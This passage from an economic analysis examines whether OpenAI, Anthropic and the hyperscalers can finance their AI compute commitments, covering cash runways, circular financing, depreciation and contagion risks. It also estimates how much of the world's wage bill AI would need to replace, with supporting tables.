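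Even if OpenAI meets its plan for 2027, it will probably need more money afterwards. The July presentation projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that still holds, OpenAI would end 2027 with around $90 billion and burn about $193 billion over the next three years, so it would have to raise another $100 billion or so. At its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, that means selling about 8% of the company, which would be easy if investors are willing. OpenAI plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, but Dina reports that two investors told the *Financial Times* it might have to accept a lower valuation.

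### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash. After capital expenditure of $482 million, it had about $3.45 billion left, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its capital expenditure was low because suppliers owned most of the chips it used. Anthropic now plans to buy some chips itself, which will use more cash. It made an operating loss in the third quarter, but 杨 reports that its cash flow was still positive, at $2.6 billion.

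*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.7 billion available on 30 September, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in undrawn credit. Its stock-market debut in November raised about $81 billion. Huxiu gives a figure of nearly $120 billion, which includes shares sold privately at the same time. Some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) provided for them to sell some of their own shares. If Anthropic received the full $81 billion, it had about $228 billion available.

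Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different things. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) describe later versions of the company's filing, which are the source of the largest totals.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
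|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from its main partners | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leased chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | A rough total for all computing, from the first filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the filing of 2 November | Rijo |
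| $900.9 billion | The same, in the filing of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion. Even the largest total leaves out some computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy. Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $125–150 billion for capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which suppliers are due to deliver between 2028 and 2031.

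Anthropic has nearly two decades to pay the $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's bill is less than the $81 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in October.

### If Anthropic's growth halves

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion. Growth at half that rate, 23.5% a quarter, is a realistic case, since October's annualised revenue works out to about $20 billion a quarter, only 19% more than in the third quarter.

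Anthropic also has costs besides computing. Its third-quarter expenses were $17.5 billion, including $9.86 billion for computing and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The remaining $5.6 billion comes to about $23 billion a year. Adding that to the $70.7 billion of commitments gives about $94 billion to pay in the year to September 2027.

| Growth each quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Left after paying $94 billion |
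|---|---|---|
| 47% | $195 billion | $101 billion |
| 23.5% | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| None | $68 billion | −$26 billion |

If growth halved, Anthropic could still pay its bills without using its savings, and it would break even at growth of about 13% a quarter. Its other costs will probably rise, and faster growth would require more computing than it has ordered so far, so the first row in particular is too favourable.

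Anthropic's bills get larger from October 2027. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, its commitments will average $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. With its other costs, Anthropic would need about $140 billion a year. Its revenue would cover that if it grew at the halved rate for one year and then stayed at around $158 billion.

A complete halt would be more serious, but Anthropic's savings would last several years. The table assumes revenue stays at October's rate and Anthropic raises no more money.

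| Period | Commitments | Other costs | Revenue | Money left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $23 billion | $81 billion | $215 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $75 billion | $263 billion | $22 billion |

The additional TPU capacity would use up Anthropic's money by early 2030. Without it, the money would last until around mid-2030 if the $451.6 billion excludes the first year's payments. Either way, Anthropic could survive about three years with no growth, even if it had to pay all its commitments. It could not afford to keep ordering larger training runs during that time, so scaling would stop well before the company failed.

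Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. These figures suggest that he has left a reasonable margin, assuming Anthropic keeps its current revenue.

### Cheaper models and customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn, and many of them are free to leave. In June its customers' contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or seven weeks of sales at October's rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. With these contracts, more of its income would be fixed in advance, as its bills are.

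Anthropic's customers have more and more alternatives, including open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. Companies that host these models don't have to recover training costs, and they compete to sell access for little more than the cost of computing. Anthropic and other developers of closed models can then charge extra only for what their models do better.

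Amazon's first open model, Ergo, came out in December and was well received in its first few days, according to Forlini. Whether a cheaper model saves a business money depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a closed model completes 80% of a company's coding tasks at $5 an attempt, an open model completes 60% at 50 cents, and a person has to repair every failure. Over 100 tasks, the open model saves $450 but leaves 20 more failures, so the closed model is cheaper overall if a repair costs more than $22.50. Most American software engineers earn more than that in half an hour.

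This is why a business may sensibly pay ten times as much for a somewhat better model. But the advantage shrinks quickly as the cheap model improves. If the open model passed 75% of the tasks and its price stayed the same, the closed model would be worth paying for only where a repair cost more than $90. A developer therefore has to keep improving its best model just to keep charging the same price.

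Closed models compete on price as well. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue, and higher use added many times that amount.

There is good evidence that customers still pay for better models. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. According to Huxiu, the top 5% of business users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost their employers around 20 times as much as users without it, who averaged just under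 $75 a month. That is about $1,500 a month for each of the top users, which is significant compared with a salary.

But customers move quickly when something better appears. Huxiu gives figures from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, matched Anthropic's best model on a general index at 40% of the cost per task, and soon took 23.9% of spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra's release, and the new model reached 33.4% in its fourth week. In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had only 5.9%, although it had been out for about as long as GPT-6 Astra had when it reached 23.9%.

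OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so these swings are larger than in the whole market. But OpenAI's total revenue followed the same pattern. It rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, when GPT-6 Astra came out, and then stopped growing as rivals released better or cheaper models. More capable models evidently attract buyers, but a developer may keep its lead for only a few weeks, and it has to pay for its computing for years.

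### When the bills fall due

Some of Anthropic's contracts are much easier to leave than others. The table combines terms reported by Sean and Zinner.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can reduce or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud computing | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
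| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums total about $34 billion a year when spread evenly over their terms, which Anthropic could comfortably pay from its present revenue. The contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. That is more than the other three combined. Anthropic could end the contract by the middle of 2027, but SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic might lose the capacity when it badly needed it.

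Anthropic can also ask its suppliers for loans or investment. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, and Amazon up to $15 billion. But Zinner notes that Google can postpone part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's money depends on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. So this support is least reliable in a downturn.

OpenAI would run out of cash first, in the first half of 2028, if its revenue stayed flat and it spent as planned. On METR's current trend, models would reach an 80% success rate on year-long tasks around the end of 2029. Anthropic's money would probably last until then without any growth, but OpenAI would need new investors, rising sales or much lower spending.

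A company and its supplier can agree to renegotiate even a contract that the company cannot cancel. A supplier might prefer late or smaller payments to a bankrupt customer and an empty data centre. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and Amazon, also own shares in it and would lose money on them if Anthropic failed. OpenAI's largest known computing contract, worth about $300 billion, is with Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to fulfil it and so may not be able to wait for its money.

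## Who finances the data centres and what happens if they stop

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so other companies must first pay for the buildings and chips. Most of that money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies that build data centres for cloud customers or for themselves. Until 2026 they could cover the cost from their own businesses. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle made $556.9 billion of capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026. This is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly AI data centres. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses brought in after ordinary bills, was a record $542.9 billion. This was the first time spending had exceeded cash flow in records going back to 2011.

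The table shows the share of third-quarter spending that the four biggest spenders could have paid for from operating cash flow. The forecasts for the year come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the cash flows come from Ehsan and from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Amazon's percentage is approximate because its spending includes some leased equipment.

| Company | Capital expenditure expected in 2026 | Third-quarter capital expenditure | Share covered by operating cash flow |
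|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | About 57% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | 82% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $39.4 billion | 147% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | 94% |

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five companies' capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. The two are now roughly equal, so if those growth rates continued, cash flow would cover 72% of spending a year from now. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in the table are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. The rating agency S&P expects the hyperscalers' spending to exceed their cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and 王 reports that S&P does not expect a recovery until 2029.

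About three quarters of hyperscaler spending is for AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (December 2025).

### Bonds, private loans and suppliers

The five companies have cut their share buybacks by 83% and are also borrowing heavily. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Even Microsoft, whose cash flow still covers its spending, sold $25 billion of bonds in October. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling new shares.

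Developers without a long record of profits need more complicated arrangements. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips without buying them. A company created for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, mostly in private credit (loans from investment funds). It buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips can be leased to someone else or sold. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss, up to $29 billion.

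Broadcom's promise covers $30 billion of the debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without the promise pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Google supports the rent on Anthropic's new data centres in a similar way, which helped the builders borrow another $15.2 billion.

Some suppliers invest in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although nobody outside the deal has paid for anything. The investment will have been a sensible way to start a market if the developer later finds enough customers. Otherwise, the chip maker loses both its investment and the developer's future orders.

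In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) count 14 such circular deals since 2023. In these deals, companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue, or about 68 cents of financing for each dollar of revenue.

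It is unclear whether a lack of money already limits construction. Epoch AI thought in August that money probably would not limit it in the near term, because lenders had agreed to provide nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives of three smaller cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck. Both may be right about different borrowers. Lenders will readily finance a project that Google or Broadcom backs, but a smaller company with large debts has to pay much more to borrow.

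### Cahn's $1.5 trillion question

David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has repeatedly calculated how much customers would have to spend to justify building the data centres. His figure was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) explains the latest figure in three steps.

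1. Take Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue for the fourth quarter and multiply it up to a full year. His total implies about $375 billion.
2. Double it, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. This gives $750 billion.
3. Double it again, to leave the cloud company and the AI developer a combined margin of 50%. This gives $1.5 trillion.

Cahn gets the same answer by doubling the $750 billion or so that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026.

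The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's construction has to bring in over its whole life, not each year. If data centres earn for five years, those built in 2026 need to bring in about $300 billion a year. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* describes the earlier $600 billion as annual revenue, which makes the requirement look much harder to meet. Cahn's four figures add up to $3.1 trillion, and he puts the lifetime revenue needed for everything built since ChatGPT's release at roughly $3 trillion.

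The annual requirement rises as companies add more data centres. If they spent $750 billion every year, after five years they would have five years' worth of data centres in use. Each year's worth would need $300 billion a year, for a total of $1.5 trillion a year. The table applies Cahn's method to the spending in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which is $777 billion for 2026 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The table assumes that each year's construction starts earning the following year and earns evenly for five years. The last two columns repeat the earlier revenue paths for the leading AI developers.

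| Year | Revenue needed if all spending is for AI | Revenue needed if three quarters is for AI | Developers' revenue if it triples yearly | Developers' revenue if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.7 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.1 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
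| 2030 | $1.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $8.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

If revenue keeps tripling, it will reach the required level in 2028 or 2029, but if growth slows, it will fall short every year. Half of the required revenue is Cahn's margin, so revenue of $1.1 trillion in 2030 would still recover the cost of construction, with a little left for electricity, staff and profit. Investors would then get a poor return but would not lose everything.

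The margin is the most questionable part of the method. An investor who wanted only a 10% annual return on $750 billion over five years would need about $990 billion in total. Cahn's figure adds $510 billion for running costs and extra profit, which may be too much or too little. Counting only the developers' sales also leaves out some benefits. Meta, for instance, uses AI mostly to make its advertising more effective, so its return appears as advertising revenue.

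Cahn himself warns that the Nvidia version will increasingly understate the cost, because it leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs and because memory has become expensive. He also thinks AI coding has made it clearer how data centres will earn their money back.

Rapid growth at the cloud companies is weaker evidence of a return on investment than it seems. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the year to the third quarter, but AI developers are among the biggest cloud customers, and some of them pay with investors' money. Cahn avoids counting that money as a return by asking how much final customers spend.

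### How long a chip earns money

A company that buys a server pays for it at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects the server to be useful. This yearly cost is called depreciation. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers, which bring in $15 billion a year after running costs.

| Assumed useful life | Yearly depreciation | Reported profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $10 billion | $5 billion profit |
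| Five years | $12 billion | $3 billion profit |
| Three years | $20 billion | $5 billion loss |

The cash is the same in every row. If the company assumes the servers will last six years but they become worthless after three, it will report $15 billion of profit over those three years and then have to write off $30 billion.

Alphabet depreciates most servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, over six years. Amazon did the same until January 2025, when it cut the period to five years for some of its equipment because AI technology was developing so fast. Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the American mortgage crash, estimates that hyperscalers will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach, who reports the estimate, doesn't know whether the number is right but agrees with Burry that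 depreciation is being understated.

The evidence on older chips is mixed. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, and Jensen Huang said "You couldn't give Hoppers away" once the successor to those chips, which include the H100, had shipped. Yet chip rental prices rose in early 2026. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, which summarises an interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, argues that H100s can gain value while chips are scarce, because better software gets more out of them. The first H100s are now about four years old, so a three-year lifespan looks too short for chips of that generation. But their owners have so far rented them out mainly during a shortage, so their earnings are weak evidence of what they would earn if there were too many chips.

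Old chips would probably keep running even then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To recover the $38 billion in five years with a 10% return, the owner needs about $10 billion a year on top of the operating costs. Once the data centre is built, though, the owner is better off running it for any income above $0.9 billion a year than switching it off. Rental prices could therefore fall by about 90% before owners had reason to shut down, although whoever paid for the chips would then lose most of the investment.

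### How trouble at one customer spreads

If OpenAI cut its orders, companies that had borrowed to build for it would suffer first, because they would lose revenue but still owe their lenders. Lenders would then charge more for new loans, builders would order fewer chips, and shares in all these companies would fall. Vamvakidis and Wu explain that circular deals make this worse, because trouble at a company that has received investment reduces its suppliers' expected revenue, the value of their stakes in it and the value of the debt behind the deals.

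Markets showed part of this pattern on 4 December 2026, after news that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its target. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI, fell 12%, and those of its competitors Nebius and IREN fell 11% (Deutscher, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, 2026). Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost about 1.5% (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

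OpenAI was only one of the causes. Nvidia fell almost 8% that day after a report that it would probably miss the deadline for a regulatory filing, which would have hurt other chip companies anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 4%, so investors evidently did not think demand for AI was collapsing everywhere. The fall in the shares of companies that build for OpenAI is the clearest sign that its trouble was spreading.

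Lenders can lose confidence quickly. In October the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds, the return a new buyer would get, had already briefly passed 15%. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15.5% in a day, Oracle's 8.8% and the server maker Dell's 11.3%. A higher yield indicates what interest lenders might want on new bonds, though it does not raise the interest on existing ones. A builder that borrowed $10 billion would pay $775 million a year in interest at 7.75%, the rate on one of Anthropic's data centres, and $1.5 billion at 15%.

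CoreWeave's chief executive replied that its contracts more than covered its debts. In June, the company expected $104 billion of revenue from its contracts and had about $50 billion of obligations. But much of that revenue depends on OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, so the contracts protect CoreWeave only as long as those customers can pay.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank puts hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. This figure is not a forecast of losses. The Bank also found that market falls had so far spread only to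 a limited extent.

### Railways and telecoms

Investors have paid for too much infrastructure before. In Britain's railway mania, share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending peaked about two years later. Shareholders had bought many shares with a small first payment, and the companies could demand the rest as building went on. The rail network more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, while many investors lost most of their money. AI companies' purchase commitments could similarly keep construction going after a crash, as long as the buyers can pay.

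The American telecoms boom lasted about five years, from 1996 to 2001. Builders relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. Dubach reports that only 5% of the installed fibre was in use by 2001, and that it took a decade to fill, during which several dozen companies went bankrupt. The internet still changed the economy, but too late to save many of the companies that had financed its cables.

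The AI boom differs from the telecoms boom in three ways. AI chips are in short supply, so there is no sign yet of anything like the 95% of fibre that lay unused. The largest builders of data centres also have other profitable businesses to fall back on, which most of the failed telecoms companies did not. However, fibre still worked well after ten years unused, whereas a chip left unused that long would be nearly worthless.

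Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning an AI data centre. The rest includes buildings and electrical equipment, which last much longer. Alphabet, for example, estimates the useful lives of its data centres at seven to 40 years. After a crash, the sites would still have power connections, which take years to obtain, but a later owner would have to buy new chips to get the sites' full value.

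### Who could keep training

If outside investors stopped lending and buying shares, the hyperscalers could keep spending at close to their present rate. Their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 would have paid for 97% of their capital expenditure, or 91% after dividends. If that cash flow grew by 23%, it would reach about $890 billion in 2027, about a fifth less than the $1.1 trillion in the Vanguard forecast. But some of this cash comes from AI developers, so it would fall if they failed. Shareholders might also insist on larger cuts than the companies needed to make.

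Google is probably in the strongest position, because it has its own models, chips, data centres and advertising business. But Google also invests in Anthropic, supplies it and guarantees its rent, so Anthropic's failure would hurt Google in several ways. Meta's operating cash flow of about $33 billion a quarter could also pay for large training runs. Microsoft has more cash than either. Anthropic could continue for some time on its savings.

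Among Chinese developers, Alibaba has a large business outside AI and depends little on American lenders. Companies that specialise in AI are more vulnerable. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent nearly 12 times its revenue in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent about six times its revenue in the first nine months. Both have since raised money on the stock market. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

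A developer that is short of money can also move chips from research to serving paying customers, if it has enough customers to use them. Epoch AI estimates that research computing made up $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. Cutting that spending would save a lot of money quickly but delay the next model.

The effect on computing power depends on how far spending falls. The table assumes that the world's AI computing power tripled in the past year, that a dollar buys 30% more of it each year, and that nobody retires any chips.

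| Yearly spending on chips | Total computing power after three years | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rises enough to keep tripling the total | 27 times today's | 2.1 years |
| Stays flat | 4.5 times | 5.4 years |
| Falls by half | 2.7 times | 7.5 years |
| Falls by two thirds | 2.2 times | 8.9 years |

Even after a severe contraction, the world's computing power would keep growing each year. If spending stayed flat, the total after three years would be a sixth of what continued tripling would have produced. The earlier guess that a crash would cut the largest training runs to about a third is milder, but reasonable, because limits on chip production would probably have ended the tripling anyway and the surviving developers could take over their failed rivals' chips.

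### Cheap second-hand capacity

If a glut pushed rental prices down by 80%, a developer with $10 billion a year could rent about five gigawatts instead of one. The largest training runs might then keep growing for a year or two even though the industry had stopped building data centres. The cheap capacity would be harder to use for training than for serving customers, because a training run needs many chips working closely together and this capacity would be scattered across different sites and types of chip. It would also run out, because nobody would build replacements at prices that did not cover the cost.

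Cheap computing would help employers more directly. The computing cost of an agent's task might fall from $50 to $10, so some work that people still do more cheaply would become technically replaceable without a better model. But prices would fall this far only if demand for AI were weak. If lenders withdrew while customers still wanted more AI, chips would remain scarce and expensive, and the surviving companies would have to outbid those customers to get them.

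## What replacing most human labour would require

Even if lenders keep paying for data centres, AI would have to take over work worth about $29 trillion a year to replace most human labour. That is half of the world's wage bill, which is about $57 trillion because world output is roughly $110 trillion a year and the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that workers receive about 52% of it. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO counts employers' social contributions and what the self-employed earn from their own work, as well as ordinary wages.

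American wages and salaries came to $12.97 trillion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic income* (2026). Half of that is about $6.5 trillion. The total leaves out benefits such as health insurance, so it is narrower than the ILO's measure.

### Would automating all remote work be enough?

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves to estimate that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages, or about $6 trillion in 2025. Dingel and Neiman found lower shares in poorer countries.

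Erdil estimates that jobs people can do from home pay $20 trillion worldwide, which is 35% of the global wage bill. 80,000 Hours puts white-collar pay at $25 trillion, which is 44%. Milkweed's *Compute as People* puts the number of knowledge workers at roughly a billion, out of about 3.6 billion people in work.

| Share of all labour in remote or office work | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
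| Jobs | 37% | About 28% |
| Wages | 46% | 35–44% |

Automating all of this work would therefore not replace most jobs or most wages. But people in other jobs also do some work at a computer, such as nurses writing notes or builders preparing estimates. If this takes up a fifth of their time and AI takes it over too, AI would have replaced about half of all tasks in the United States, measured by working time, as well as 57% of American wages and 48–55% of the world's. It would still not have replaced most jobs, because workers such as these nurses and builders would keep theirs.

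Work that people can do from home may also be hard for AI. The 37% of US jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimate can be done entirely from home include most teaching and management jobs, which depend heavily on dealing with other people.

### How much of the wage bill AI companies need

By Cahn's method, the data centres in use in 2030 would need to bring in $1.4–1.8 trillion a year. The higher figure is about 3% of the world's wages, or 9% of the pay for remote work. Spread across a billion knowledge workers, $1.8 trillion a year comes to $150 a month each, about twice what Claude costs for the average business user who doesn't use its coding agent. The industry could earn this much by selling tools to people who keep their jobs.

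A single developer needs much less. Anthropic, for example, would need $140 billion a year until 2030 for its commitments and other costs, or about 0.25% of the world's wages.

The comparison changes if AI companies earn their money by replacing workers, because employers will switch to AI only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces. The table shows how much work AI would have to replace to bring in $1.8 trillion a year, depending on how much AI companies earn for each dollar of wages they replace.

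| Revenue for each dollar of wages replaced | Wages replaced | Share of the world's wages |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.8 trillion | 3% |
| 50 cents | $3.6 trillion | 6% |
| 20 cents | $9 trillion | 16% |
| 10 cents | $18 trillion | 32% |
| 5 cents | $36 trillion | 63% |

At most of these prices, the industry would earn its required return long before AI had replaced half of all human work. At about six cents, it would reach both thresholds at the same time. At lower prices, AI could replace half of all human work and the industry would still not earn the required return.

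### Bottlenecks

Automating half of all work would not make the economy unlimited, because people would still have to do the other half. Suppose a product always needs the same mix of tasks, and AI takes over a share s of the work completely, at no cost. Workers can then spend all their time on the rest, so output per worker rises to at most

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Automating half the work (s = 0.5) at most doubles output, and automating nine tenths (s = 0.9) multiplies it by at most ten. The gain is smaller if the AI takes time and people have to wait for it. If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, the project still takes 19 hours, so output rises 5.3-fold.

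In practice, people can often make up for having less of one thing by using more of another. A company with unlimited free software might need fewer clerks, for instance. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the mix is fixed and higher when substitution is easier. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model in which σ is below one, so that every task is essential. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In their model, if labour is the only scarce input and all workers are equally good at every task, the limit becomes

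(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Both limits assume that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI took over office work, many accountants would have to become electricians or carers. If nobody moves, the exponent is only σ / (1 − σ). The table uses Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of σ = 0.3.

| Share of work automated | Fixed mix, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves |
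|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Half | 2 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |

The top right figure is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for automating all cognitive work. They assume that this work earns a third of American output, and find that an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by only about 18%. The result depends heavily on σ, and at σ = 0.75 output would more than triple.

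There is reasonable evidence that σ is low. Most studies of how easily machines can substitute for labour find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ in the model should be lower still. Computers' share of American business income also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, because computing became so cheap that people used far more of it while spending a smaller share of their money on it.

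The same thing could happen to AI. If AI's share of world output stayed between 3.0% and 4.3%, AI would earn $3.3–4.7 trillion a year. That is well above the $1.8 trillion the industry needs in 2030, but less than half of Todd's $10 trillion. AI revenue could therefore level off while AI kept taking over more work.

Weak links also help explain why people can keep their jobs when AI does much of the work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Jones expects wages to fall where AI takes over every task in a job, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

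Jones and Tonetti's long-run forecasts are less certain than their formula. To calibrate the model, they needed to know how much work machines had taken over since 1950. They got this figure from ChatGPT's research tool and call it a "heroic measurement". If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in the model is only 13% higher in 2060 than it would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive by around 2060.

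Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because of earlier automation. The formula is compatible with either forecast. A task remains a weak link only if machines can't learn to do it, and past data on σ can't show which tasks those will be. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do everything, but if people must always do 5% of the work, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people themselves improve.

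### Computing power for a digital workforce

Automating remote work would also take a lot of chips. The number depends partly on how many tokens a model needs to do a year of one person's work, and estimates of that vary widely.

| Basis | Output tokens for a year of work |
|---|---|
| The speed at which people think | 60 million |
| A model writing 100 tokens a second during working hours | About 700 million |
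| What GPT-5 used on METR's tasks | 200 million to 2 billion |

The first and last rows follow from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, assuming 2,000 hours of work a year. The middle row comes from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* rightly describes the number of tokens needed for useful work as poorly measured.

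Agents also read far more than they write, and developers charge for both. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and that most of what it reads is text it has already processed, which costs less. On those assumptions, $300 bought about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 in May, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model. That is $60 or $12 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading.

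| Tokens a year | Yearly cost with Kimi K2.6 | Yearly cost with Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | $720 | $3,600 |
| 700 million | $8,400 | $42,000 |
| 2 billion | $24,000 | $120,000 |

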